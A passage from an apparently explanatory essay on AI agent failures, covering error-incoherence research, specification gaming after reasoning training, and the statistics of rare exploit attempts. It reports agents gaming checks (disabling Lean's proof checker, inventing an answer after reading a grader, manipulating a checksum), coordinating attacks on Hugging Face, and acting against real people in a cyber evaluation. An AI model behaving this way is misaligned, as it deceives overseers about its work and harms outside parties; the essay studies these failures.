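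In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also split the runs on each SWE-bench task by whether they took more or fewer actions than the median. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar scores. They found the same on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These comparisons help control for difficulty, but they don't rule out every explanation based on the tasks. For example, some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible.

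The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

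### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that "incoherence" in this sense differs greatly from the usual meaning. The measure is a ratio, so a model with a tiny error can score as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors, and that bias from a lack of ability is not evidence of what a model is inclined to do.

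In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They added that the paper hadn't studied whether errors *within* a run are consistent with each other.

That distinction matters a lot for agents. The terminal agent that built a website in the wrong directory made one mistake and then acted on it consistently for 17 steps. If it made a different early mistake in each of 30 runs, its error-incoherence could be high even though its actions looked consistent within each run.

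Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He considers the link with task length extremely robust, and says the results for model size show only that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. He would prefer a model whose errors are mostly variance, because its bad behaviour is less likely to serve the same goal across copies and over time. That preference is reasonable if the copies act independently, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages and coordinated their work.

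Another critical essay, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

Even a very high error-incoherence wouldn't show that exploitation is rare. An agent that successfully exploits the SWE-bench tests passes them, so the measure records no error. An unsuccessful exploit could add to either part of the error, depending on whether the agent makes the same attempt every time.

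The paper doesn't claim that it would. Its authors believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaws in how they specified success. They divide bias into a part that comes from the model missing its training objective and a part that comes from the objective missing what people wanted:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

*The Hot Mess of AI* raises the concern that, when the objective is badly specified, $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ could come to dominate as models improve, because greater ability reduces the other sources of error. Its revised blog post concludes that people should worry relatively *more* about reward hacking. The study is therefore poor support for the view that agents optimize too weakly to exploit their tests.

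### Exploitation after reasoning training

Models also exploit their tasks when honest success is difficult, and training them to reason makes this worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models from 2025 in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. It defines "specification gaming" as an action that scores well but that the developers or users didn't intend.

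In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete several tasks described in text files, but one file is empty. The model has information that a loose check will look only for an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking script and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In the sales setting, there aren't enough valid sales to meet the quota, but the model's emails contain several invalid ones it could record.

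The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model exploited more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding fits the idea that the models learned exploits in training, since much of the reasoning training used coding problems. They may also have learned a way of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

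Part of the increase could come from ability, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in settings such as data entry to exploit them. Of the three factors, reasoning training could have raised discovery, use or both. The trained models also mentioned the relevant features of the task more often, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models thought about those features more or just wrote down more of their thinking.

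The size of the effect also depends heavily on the test. Reasoning training raised exploitation by 56% between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Thaman found a 23-fold difference, from 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, says any such multiplier should come with the absolute rates and the task design.

The evidence on difficulty comes mostly from elsewhere, including Thaman's harder task variants. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study, though, one of the highest exploitation rates was on easy programming problems. Each of these problems had one incorrect test, so easier problems were easier to exploit but no easier to pass honestly, as on *ImpossibleBench*.

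Their results show that telling models they could skip an impossible data-entry task brought exploitation below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, giving models a way out greatly reduced exploitation by OpenAI's and xAI's models but left it about the same or slightly higher in the others.

The two lessons are compatible. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how varied errors are on tasks where passing the check meant success, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured what models do when the check is wrong. In the first study, a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. In the second, higher reasoning effort raised the exploit rate for all six models tested, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. A model that thinks for longer may correct more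 of its random mistakes and also notice more shortcuts.

### How one agent can be both

Confusion is about whether an agent's beliefs are accurate, and exploitation is about what it is trying to do, so an agent can show both in the same run, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent tried to cheat in two ways and succeeded with one. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks that proofs are valid. It turned on a debugging option that skips this check, submitted an invalid proof and received full reward. It also tried to tamper with saved build files but abandoned the attempt, and the edit never became part of its submission.

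Confusion can also lead to exploitation. Suppose an agent that considers only the score estimates a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 30% chance of passing by an exploit. If its real chance of solving it honestly is 80%, it will cheat only because it underestimated that chance.

The opposite mistake, overconfidence, hides a willingness to exploit. If the real chance of honest success is 5% but the agent believes it is 80%, it will carry on honestly and probably fail, and reviewers will correctly label the failure as confusion. A newer version that is better at noticing when its work is failing may look for a shortcut on the same task. Exploitation would then rise even though the newer version is no more willing to cheat.

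In many of today's confused failures, the agent may think it is succeeding and so have no reason to cheat. Terminal agents often kept working after their decisive error with no visible sign of a problem, and agents on OWE-Bench overestimated their hidden scores.

### Learned shortcuts and exploits found by search

When an agent exploits a task, three observations help distinguish a shortcut it learned in training from an exploit it found by searching during the run.

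| Observation | If the shortcut was learned | If the agent searched for it | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | It appears early, before a serious honest attempt | It follows failed attempts or probing of the verifier | Agents may stop once an exploit works, which places exploits late in the run |
| Novelty | The same trick appears on unrelated tasks | The exploit depends on details the agent had to discover | Many benchmarks share the same weaknesses |
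| Persistence after a block | The agent repeats the blocked action or returns to honest work | It finds a different route | Training may have taught the agent to look for another route |

Timing would be more informative if researchers counted the steps between when an agent first sees the weakness and when it first uses it. An agent with a learned shortcut should need few steps, even if it encounters the weakness late.

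Novelty is easiest to judge when an exploit depends on an unusual feature of one task, as when GPT-5.6 Sol manipulated a checksum to improve its luck in simulated battles. The attackers in Zhong and colleagues' audit more often reused familiar methods, such as reading answers from unprotected files or replacing system programs. They had been told to cheat, so this shows which methods they knew or could easily find, not which ones agents use by habit.

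Blocking an exploit and running the agent again is probably the most useful test. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies of reward hacking report whether the behaviour persists after researchers close the loophole. Many of the tasks in Zhong and colleagues' audit had several exploits, so an agent that searches for them would often have another to find. A single memorized trick would not explain how long the model kept trying in AISI's exercise, which was accidentally impossible.

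These tests should all state the same time limit, because Cole and colleagues found that the limit can affect even runs that never reach it. An agent that gives up after a block may have run out of ideas, or it may think it is short of time.

If an exploit requires search, models should use it less when they can't reason first. But the two Claude models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning effort exploited most, or tied for most, with reasoning turned off, so at least some of their exploits seem to be immediate responses. OpenAI's models showed the strongest increase with more reasoning, which fits deliberate search better. These results are averages over eight different settings, so they don't show whether any particular exploit was immediate or deliberate.

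### Rare attempts and worst cases

A low exploit rate can still mean that an attempt is almost certain somewhere. If each run has probability $r$ of containing one, the chance of at least one attempt in $N$ independent runs is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-r)^N$$

The overall rate on OWE-Bench is roughly 1.3%. At that rate, we would expect 13 attempts in 1,000 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a million.

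This calculation depends on the runs being independent and having similar risks. If only 2% of tasks offer an exploit and all 1,000 runs are on one randomly chosen task, the chance of seeing any exploit is at most 2%. Runs are also not independent when agents share messages, because one agent's discovery can lead to hundreds of attempts.

An average can also hide the requests most likely to produce a rare behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a given undesirable behaviour, such as taking power-seeking actions or helping with dangerous chemistry. The highest probability they found grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Researchers using this method must choose which behaviour to look for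 in advance.

None of this tells us how bad the attempts will be. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that reach the worst case, such as serious harm to people outside the test. The chance of at least one such case is

$$1 - (1-rs)^N$$

With $r = 1.3\%$ and 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one run reaches the worst case is about 12% if one attempt in 100 reaches it, and 0.13% if one in 10,000 does. If no attempt can reach it, the chance is zero, however many attempts there are.

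Small samples can't settle the value of $s$. Even if none of the 38 attempts on OWE-Bench was of the worst kind, and the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on $s$ would be about 7.6%. That would allow up to a 63% chance of at least one worst case in 1,000 runs. A limit from engineering tasks also might not apply to cyber tasks, where agents may have different tools and access.

The severity of an attempt depends partly on what the agent can reach. In a closed test environment, an attempt to steal the answers may do no more than spoil a score. In a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.
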